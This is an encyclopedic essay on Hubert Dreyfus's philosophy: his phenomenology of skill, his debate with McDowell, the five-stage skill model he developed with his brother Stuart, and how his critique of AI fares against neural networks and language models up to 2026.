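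Dreyfus thought this misdescribed experience. In *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, Gehrman and Schwenkler collect his counterexamples, which include rolling over in bed and drumming one's fingers during a dull lecture. He was especially fond of citing the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and not realized it until a moment or so later. Dreyfus allowed that people monitor themselves when they are learning a skill or when conditions are difficult, but he thought Searle was wrong to treat such monitoring as part of every action.

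The finger-drumming is a weak example because Searle could deny that it is intentional. Bird's pass is a much better one. It had a goal, it was a response to where the other players were, and Bird would certainly have called it his own. Searle's main reply, in the Festschrift, was that phenomenology can only describe how things seem, not how they are. Bird's report is evidence against a conscious plan to pass, but not against a representation of the goal in his brain. Gehrman and Schwenkler suggest a more modest reading, in which Dreyfus wanted to offer an account at least as plausible as the standard one, rather than refute it.

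### Merleau-Ponty and the debate with John McDowell

Dreyfus relied mainly on Merleau-Ponty for his positive account of action, particularly on the ideas of the "intentional arc" and "maximal grip". Merleau-Ponty wrote that the intentional arc projects around us our past, our future and our human setting. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, Dreyfus took this to describe how skill and perception shape each other. When someone learns a skill, situations begin to call for particular responses from her, as a gap between two defenders calls for a pass. She does not build up a stock of mental representations. In another paper, Dreyfus describes skills as "stored" in dispositions to respond to these "solicitations" from situations. Maximal grip is the body's tendency to adjust until it has the best hold on a situation. For example, a gallery visitor steps back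 from a large painting until she can see it properly, without calculating the distance.

Dreyfus used these ideas against McDowell in 2005, in his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. According to PhilArchive, he began with the C. I. Lewis course that had made him give up physics. Lewis had been arguing that knowledge needs an indubitable "Given", something present in experience before we apply any concepts to it. Many later philosophers rejected this as a myth, objecting that a bare sensation might cause a belief but could not be a reason for it, since a reason must be something one can think.

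McDowell's solution in *Mind and World* (1994) was that experience already involves concepts. When an adult sees that a cup is on the table, what she sees is already in a form that she can judge, doubt or cite as a reason. She does not need a word for everything she sees. She can remember a shade of color that she cannot name and think of it as "that shade".

Dreyfus agreed that the Given was a myth but accused McDowell of another one, the "Myth of the Mental". Dan Zahavi explains in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority* that Dreyfus meant the view that everything intelligible to us is conceptual. Dreyfus objected that this view leaves out coping skills we share with infants and higher animals, which have no concepts of this kind. He repeated the objection in *Overcoming the myth of the mental* (2006). The appeal to infants is not decisive, because McDowell's claim, as Masters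 stresses in *Beyond Mythology*, was about adults. McDowell can say that learning a language changes how adults perceive, so Dreyfus needs the stronger claim that adults still have the infant's kind of skill, more or less unaltered, beneath their conceptual abilities.

McDowell held that an action can involve concepts without any deliberation. He never said that experts deliberate, so this was not what he and Dreyfus disagreed about. They discussed Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who developed trouble making the routine throw to first base. Dreyfus attributed the trouble to Knoblauch's having started to think about his throwing. McDowell replied that even when Knoblauch was playing well and paying no attention to his movements, he knew that he was throwing to first to get the runner out. McDowell considered this knowledge conceptual and part of the throw itself.

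Dreyfus and McDowell disagree about what guides the details of the throw, such as its timing and force. Joseph Schear, who edited a collection of essays on the debate, argues that a person can reason only about something definite, which they can pick out and recognize again. Dreyfus thought that a fully absorbed expert experiences only "attractive and repulsive forces" that draw her one way or another. If Dreyfus is right, Knoblauch could not report afterwards what had guided his arm, because he never had it in a form he could think about. McDowell could reply that Knoblauch threw "like this", as with the unnamed color, but that helps only if Knoblauch can still identify what "this" was.

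In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of Schear's collection, *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, thinks McDowell never answered this point. "I was trying to get him out" is true but banal, and it doesn't explain why the arm moved when and how it did. McDowell also said that a chess master playing blitz, with almost no time to think, can explain his moves afterwards. Dreyfus could treat these explanations as reconstructions. Rouse tried to reconcile the two by suggesting that Dreyfus was describing what happens in an expert's mind, while McDowell was describing the standards we can hold the expert to. The reviewer rejects this because McDowell claimed that experience is open to concepts throughout, and Dreyfus denied it.

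Dreyfus's factual claims are weaker. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, contributed the only essay that directly challenges his picture of expertise. She notes that Knoblauch never said thinking was his problem. Dancers she knew thought a good deal on stage, and might whisper "stretch-lift-whoosh" to themselves to stay focused. In her experience, performances on autopilot were dull. The reviewer adds that highly experienced pilots analyze more than less experienced ones, which helps them when something goes wrong. Zahavi objects that Dreyfus goes further than his own sources, since Heidegger and Sartre both thought that absorbed people keep some implicit awareness of themselves.

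The reviewer's most interesting example is from cricket. Many batsmen believe they keep their eye on the ball, and have a strong experience of doing so, but experiments show that they don't. This counts against McDowell's confidence that experts know what they are doing. But it is just as much a problem for Dreyfus, because the experts' reports he relied on, such as Larry Bird's account of what he was thinking, could also be wrong.

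### Books with Rabinow, Kelly and Taylor

Dreyfus liked to write with other people. In the early 1980s he and Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, published *Michel Foucault: Beyond Structuralism and Hermeneutics*. Foucault was a French philosopher and historian who studied how institutions such as prisons and clinics shape what people can know and who they become. The title refers to two methods that Dreyfus and Rabinow thought Foucault had moved past: explaining what people do by hidden systems of rules, and searching it for a deeper meaning. Sluga calls the book the first comprehensive treatment of Foucault, at least for English readers. Foucault probably appealed to Dreyfus because both started from practices rather than beliefs. Taylor criticized Foucault in the Festschrift, arguing that human practices always involve some view of what is good, which people can understand better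 by putting it into words, and that Foucault had overlooked this.

*All Things Shining* (2011), written with Kelly, was an unexpected best-seller, according to Times Higher Education. Dreyfus and Kelly read Homer, Dante, Melville and others to ask how people can find meaning without a shared religion. They thought Homer's Greeks were good at letting things outside themselves move them, and that modern people could recover some of this, partly through skill. The ethical difficulty is that something evil can also move a crowd, so people need a way to tell when to resist. Dreyfus and Kelly were still discussing a sequel a few months before Dreyfus died.

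Dreyfus and Taylor worked together repeatedly, and in 2015 they published *Retrieving Realism*. The book rejects the idea that we know the world only through representations in the mind, which Taylor had already attacked in his Festschrift essay. They argued that people are in direct contact with things because they handle them and move among them. They also held that even if all understanding depends on human practices, science can describe things as they are in themselves and not only as they are for us.

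### Teaching, students and honors

Dreyfus refused to teach any book he felt he already understood well enough. Kelly says that Dreyfus spent much of his class time bringing students to the edge of his own understanding and then asking them how to go on. He asked them because his subject was human existence, about which anyone alive had evidence, and because he thought the history of philosophy had covered up the basic phenomena. A freshman who had read none of it might see further than a graduate student. His lecture courses overflowed, and people stood in his graduate seminars.

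From about 2006, Berkeley put recordings of some courses online for free. Dreyfus's course "Man, God, and Society in Western Literature" became the 58th most popular webcast on iTunes and brought him listeners from outside academic philosophy.

Closer to Truth lists Charles Guignon, Mark Wrathall, Sean Kelly, John Haugeland and John Richardson among Dreyfus's students who went on to work on Heidegger and phenomenology. In his Festschrift essay, Haugeland opposes some of Dreyfus's views on *Being and Time*. Another student, Eric Kaplan, became a television writer, and Professor Hubert Farnsworth in the cartoon series *Futurama* is named in Dreyfus's honor.

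Dreyfus won the Harbison Prize for teaching in 1968, the year he moved to Berkeley, but it almost certainly honored his teaching at MIT. The Danforth Foundation gave these awards to college teachers across the country. Meyer (1967) reported that December in *The Faculty*, a column in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, that the 1968 winners had already received their awards at a dinner in Washington. Meyer (1968) reported in the same column that the foundation held its next ceremony in November 1968 and called those the 1969 awards. Even if Dreyfus's prize was one of these, he had barely started at Berkeley.

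Dreyfus was president of the American Philosophical Association's Pacific Division, one of three regional divisions, each with its own president. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2001. He held a Guggenheim Fellowship and an honorary doctorate from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, according to an author biography on AbeBooks. The university honored him for his work on artificial intelligence and his interpretation of European philosophers.

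The Festschrift has 29 essays, and ten of the contributors were former students. Several essays apply Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger well outside philosophy. Patricia Benner writes on nursing, Flores on business, and Spinosa on Marilyn Monroe as a kind of living god. In the foreword, Rorty credited Dreyfus with doing more than anyone to make American philosophy "less parochial". According to Prospect, he added that Dreyfus had even tried to persuade him that Husserl was "not nearly as pointless" as he might have thought. The cover of the first volume shows Dreyfus in an open sports car, and the second uses the same picture with Heidegger in the passenger seat.

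## Work with Stuart Dreyfus and the later arguments about AI

Hubert Dreyfus thought that common sense is mostly know-how, and that no one could turn it into facts and rules for a computer. But a critic could agree and still suppose that the brain stores this know-how as rules we are unaware of. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) admitted that for years he had no argument against this. His brother Stuart eventually gave him one, based on an account of how people learn skills.

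Unlike Hubert, Stuart was an insider in computing. At RAND he programmed the JOHNNIAC, an early computer, and wrote *Applied Dynamic Programming* with the mathematician Richard Bellman. Dynamic programming is a method for problems that require a series of decisions, such as finding the shortest route across a city. One works out the shortest distance from each intersection to the destination, starting with the nearest intersections, and then picks the best turn at every corner, without having to compare whole routes.

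In 1962 Stuart also simplified some mathematics by Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, using only the chain rule of calculus. The same mathematics underlies backpropagation, now the standard way of training neural networks. Backpropagation works backward from an error in the output to find how much each connection contributed to it. Stuart received his Harvard doctorate in applied mathematics in 1964, the same year Hubert received his in philosophy. Stuart became a professor at Berkeley in operations research, the mathematics of planning and decisions.

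### The five stages of skill

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, set out the account for the US Air Force. The idea seems to have been mainly Stuart's. In a later summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), he called it his own model, developed in collaboration with Hubert. In its later form, a chess player goes through these stages:

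1. A novice follows rules about things that anyone can recognize without experience. She might add up the standard values of the pieces to see who is ahead.
2. An advanced beginner has seen enough games to recognize patterns such as a weak king's side. She learned them from examples, not from a definition in terms of pieces and squares.
3. A competent player chooses a goal, such as attacking the king, and judges the position by what matters to that goal.
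4. A proficient player sees straight away what the position is about, for example that White must attack on the king's side, but still has to work out how.
5. An expert sees the position and the right move comes to mind with it.

The brothers' 1980 model had no separate stage for the advanced beginner. Its fifth stage was mastery, meaning the moments when an expert is completely absorbed and stops monitoring her own performance.

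Hubert stressed that learners rely on rules at first and later stop using them. An expert can still recall the rules, but if she acts on them she becomes as halting and clumsy as a beginner.

The evidence came mostly from skilled people's own reports. The brothers drew on David Sudnow's detailed description of how he learned to improvise jazz, on the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's work on how beginners and experienced players see a chessboard, and on interviews with pilots. They did without controlled experiments, arguing that a laboratory distorts skill. They cited a study in which judges followed the published guidelines on bail and sentencing in a laboratory, but in court relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers.

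Their best experimental evidence came from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and subjects must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people say A and 4, or only A. In a 1972 version, subjects imagined they were postal workers checking that every sealed letter had a fivepenny stamp. Of 24 people, 22 solved this version, but only seven solved an abstract one with the same logic.

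So familiarity helps a great deal, but the experiment does not show that learners go through five stages or that experts have no unconscious rules. In 1980 the brothers conceded that they had no argument in principle against stored rules, and said only that there was no experimental evidence for them.

WordDisk's *Dreyfus model of skill acquisition* mentions criticism by the psychologists Gobet and Chassy, who have proposed a different theory of intuition. Chess is also an awkward example, because grandmasters calculate. Dreyfus allowed for this in a 1992 footnote, saying that a grandmaster sees the move first and then checks where it leads. The brothers also thought chess unusual, because a future position is as complete and meaningful to the player as the one on the board, which is rarely true of decisions elsewhere. This is a reasonable reply, but if checking often changes the move, the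 grandmaster's choice does not depend on intuition alone.

Even so, teachers continue to use the model. According to *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training*, a 2025 review, the model was the most cited framework in the literature on procedural training in that field, though it gives little guidance on how closely to supervise a learner at each stage.

### *Mind Over Machine* and neural networks

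The brothers published *Mind Over Machine* in 1986, at the height of the enthusiasm for expert systems. Engineers built these programs by interviewing specialists and turning what they said into rules. Brey notes that Hubert had once been fairly hopeful about them, since specialized knowledge seemed to need little common sense. In the book, he and Stuart predicted that such systems could become competent but not expert. They also predicted that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent machines, would fail. The Japanese government closed the project in 1992 and conceded that it had made little difference to the world computer market.

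Their prediction about chess failed in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which Brey classes as symbolic AI, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Brey defends Dreyfus by arguing that chess has a limited space of possible moves that a machine can search, while medicine and economics do not. He is right about the difference, but the error was still awkward for the brothers because they had used chess as a main example of expertise. Deep Blue's win did not, however, refute their account of how human grandmasters think.

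Edward Feigenbaum, a leading advocate of expert systems, thought that experts still follow the rules they began with, only unconsciously. His example was tying shoelaces, which we learn by a rule and later do without thinking. Dreyfus answered that one might as well say people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels are now using invisible ones. The reply shows that Feigenbaum's conclusion does not follow, but not that it is false, since people plainly do keep some things they learned as beginners.

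Newell and Simon's stronger argument was that the main evidence for their view was the absence of any specific rival explanation of how people or machines act intelligently. A description of how expertise feels does not provide one, so in *Mind Over Machine* the brothers suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of whole situations, paired with responses that had worked. It could then match a new situation to an old one without comparing them feature by feature. Dreyfus later admitted that this was vague and implausible, and that no one had found anything like holograms in the brain.

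Neural networks gave the Dreyfus brothers a much better answer. The designer supplies examples of inputs with the correct outputs, and training adjusts the connections until the network's outputs come close to the correct ones. The network needs neither rules nor stored past cases. Hubert compared himself and Stuart to Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, coming out of a manhole with a red flag just as the revolutionaries arrive.

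In their 1988 article *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the Dreyfus brothers asked why the field had neglected neural networks for so long. They put much of the blame on a 1969 book by Minsky and Papert, in which they proved that single-layer networks could not do certain tasks, such as telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even, without an absurdly large number of parts. The proofs did not apply to networks with more layers, but Minsky and Papert gave the impression that those were no more promising. The brothers attributed the book's success partly to a philosophical prejudice in favor of breaking everything into simple elements. But they admitted that symbolic programs were then solving harder problems with less computing.

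They also hoped networks would show that a system can have a skill without a theory of its subject. NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, provided some support. Researchers who trained it from different starting points found no consistent set of features in its inner units. When Dreyfus reported this, he withdrew a 1988 argument that one more correction would change what the units stood for. He now saw that the argument begged the question, because a network that had found the right theory would need no more correcting.

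The brothers still had serious doubts about networks, mainly about generalization. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network has to learn the one people would pick. Dreyfus told the story of an army project to train a network on photographs of a forest with and without tanks. The network did well on the first photographs but failed on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source for the story, which is probably a legend, but the problem it illustrates is real. A designer can exclude unwanted patterns beforehand, but Dreyfus argued that the common sense then belongs to the designer rather than the network.

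They were more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of an expert's answers. A backgammon program had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. It learned a value for each position, much as dynamic programming gives a distance for each intersection. But somebody has to decide what to reward, and everyday life has nothing like the rules of backgammon to settle this. Dreyfus also thought that a program could not learn what was relevant by keeping statistics, because features matter in combination and the number of combinations grows exponentially. He concluded that substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

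### The MIT talk and "Heideggerian AI"

In March 1986 graduate students at MIT's AI Lab invited Dreyfus to speak, and the lab's director, Patrick Winston, allowed it. Dreyfus called his talk "Why AI Researchers Should Study *Being and Time*" and argued, as he had in 1972, that people deal with the world itself rather than a model of it in their heads.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the lab, was saying something similar. Earlier robots had planned their movements using an internal description of the room, which went out of date whenever anything moved. Brooks's robots kept checking their sensors instead. He denied getting this from Heidegger, but he said Dreyfus was right that the way people operate in the world depends on having a body.

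Philip Agre, one of the lab's researchers, drew explicitly on Heidegger. With David Chapman he wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi treated things according to their role in what the player was doing, whereas most programs would have kept a record of each block and its position. Chapman's everyday example was "the cup I am drinking from", which picks out different cups at different times. Dreyfus wrote in 2007 that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger better than Dreyfus himself had. Dreyfus had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of objects, equipment, while Agre saw that a person absorbed in a task responds to possibilities for action.

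But he thought neither approach was good enough. Neither Brooks's robots nor Pengi learned. The robots responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings, like ants, and Agre had decided beforehand what could matter in Pengi's game. So both avoided the relevance problem without solving it. Dreyfus was harsher about Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks later built in collaboration with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He called it a failure and another case of the first-step fallacy. Dennett told him that a lack of graduate students had slowed progress. Dreyfus replied that the students would have stayed if there had been real progress.

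Dreyfus preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits learn smells. Freeman found that when a rabbit learned a new smell, its patterns of brain activity for all the other smells also changed. Dreyfus took this to mean that a rabbit's whole past experience with carrots shapes its response to the carrot in front of it, without the rabbit looking up a stored fact about carrots or needing to search for what is relevant.

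Freeman had programmed his model on a computer, but Dreyfus thought that even this would not produce human intelligence. He thought a programmer would have to give the machine a detailed model of the needs, pleasures, pains, bodies and culture that make things matter to people. He said such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". This objection is strange because Dreyfus had welcomed neural networks for their ability to learn what nobody could state explicitly.

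### Whether AI is possible

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. In 2012 Dreyfus gave his most direct answer to people who expected this. He thought they were committing the first-step fallacy, like someone who climbs a hill and thinks she will reach the sky if she keeps going. He also thought many of them were really hoping to live forever, with their minds turned into information, and he suggested that we face up to having mortal bodies and perhaps even enjoy it. This may be good advice, but bad reasons for hoping for a singularity don't show that it won't happen.

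Dreyfus also said in 2012 that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. In 1992 he had written that no one had proved it impossible. The two statements are strictly consistent, since one can lack proof either way. But the 1992 remark was about symbolic AI, and in the same text he had accepted that engineers could in principle produce AI in restricted domains by copying mechanisms in the brain. That is a reason to think at least some AI is possible, and it is hard to reconcile with his 2012 statement. His timing was also unlucky, because later that year a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

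### Dreyfus's claims and the AI of 2025 and 2026

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examine Dreyfus's 1965 paper as one of five well-known forecasts. In *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of that discussion, they judge that he was often right, and for the right reasons, especially about the ambiguity of language. But they think he was wrong about the limits of digital machines, which by the time they wrote could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

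AI has advanced much further since. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that run on digital computers. They hold conversations, complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. How much this counts against Dreyfus depends on which of his claims is at issue.

Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not yield common sense. The most serious attempt to produce it this way was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team tried to write down millions of things that everybody knows, such as the fact that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success, but Dreyfus expected it to fail because each added fact would make the relevant ones harder to find. Cyc found some commercial uses, but by 2001, according to Brey, people no longer expected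 it to solve machine translation. The systems that now translate well learned from examples.

A defender of symbolic AI could say that one failed project proves little, and that a trained network is only exact arithmetic, so formal rules that reproduce intelligent behavior do exist. I think the second point has some force against Dreyfus's more general argument of 1972, in which he denied that there could be such rules. But nobody wrote these rules down, and it is hard to see how anybody could have.

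Dreyfus also claimed, wrongly, that digital computers could not handle everyday language and open-ended problems. One of Lenat's examples of the difficulty was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." We know that "it" means the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it," "it" would mean the window. Dreyfus thought we understand this by imagining how we would feel, which a store of facts could not do. Current language models routinely get such sentences right. When they work on a large program, they also have to find the few files that matter among thousands, which is a practical form of the relevance problem. They do not need a separate statistic for every combination of features, so the exponential growth that worried Dreyfus did not stop them.

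His best defense is that by 1992 he was mainly attacking symbolic programs, which in his view did not include neural networks. This defends much of his philosophy but not his forecast, because he expected networks to get stuck too. Another defense is that language models make things up and sometimes miss the obvious, but people do too, as Papert had already objected in 1968.

Mathematics is a difficult case for Dreyfus even though it is formal. A computer can check a finished proof, which provides the kind of clear reward that he thought everyday life lacked. Finding a proof is harder, because mathematicians have no rule for choosing which idea to try. They have to tell the essential from the inessential, which was one of the abilities he had said digital programs lacked.

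Dreyfus's claim that human-like intelligence requires a body and human needs is the hardest to assess. Brey distinguishes two versions. Dreyfus may have meant that one needs a body to think, which is implausible for abstract thought, since paralyzed people can still reason. Or he may have meant that one needs a body to develop intelligence. Children first use words and numbers for things they can see and handle, and abstract thinking may grow out of this.

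Lenat's side could cite Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved around in the world. This was a good reply about Madeleine, but it does not apply to a language model, which can learn from text without feelings, social skills or a body.

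Dreyfus's defenders can answer that people with bodies wrote the text, and that the model got its sense of what matters from millions of people who acquired it by living. This is probably true, and it may explain why learning from text works so well. But it also means that a machine can acquire much of this sense without having a body or needs of its own, which Dreyfus did not expect.

Dreyfus could still say that nothing matters to a language model the way a carrot matters to a hungry rabbit, so its intelligence is not really like ours. A model could solve more problems without refuting this claim. But Dreyfus used bodily needs to explain how people can tell what is relevant, and machines without such needs now do this quite well.
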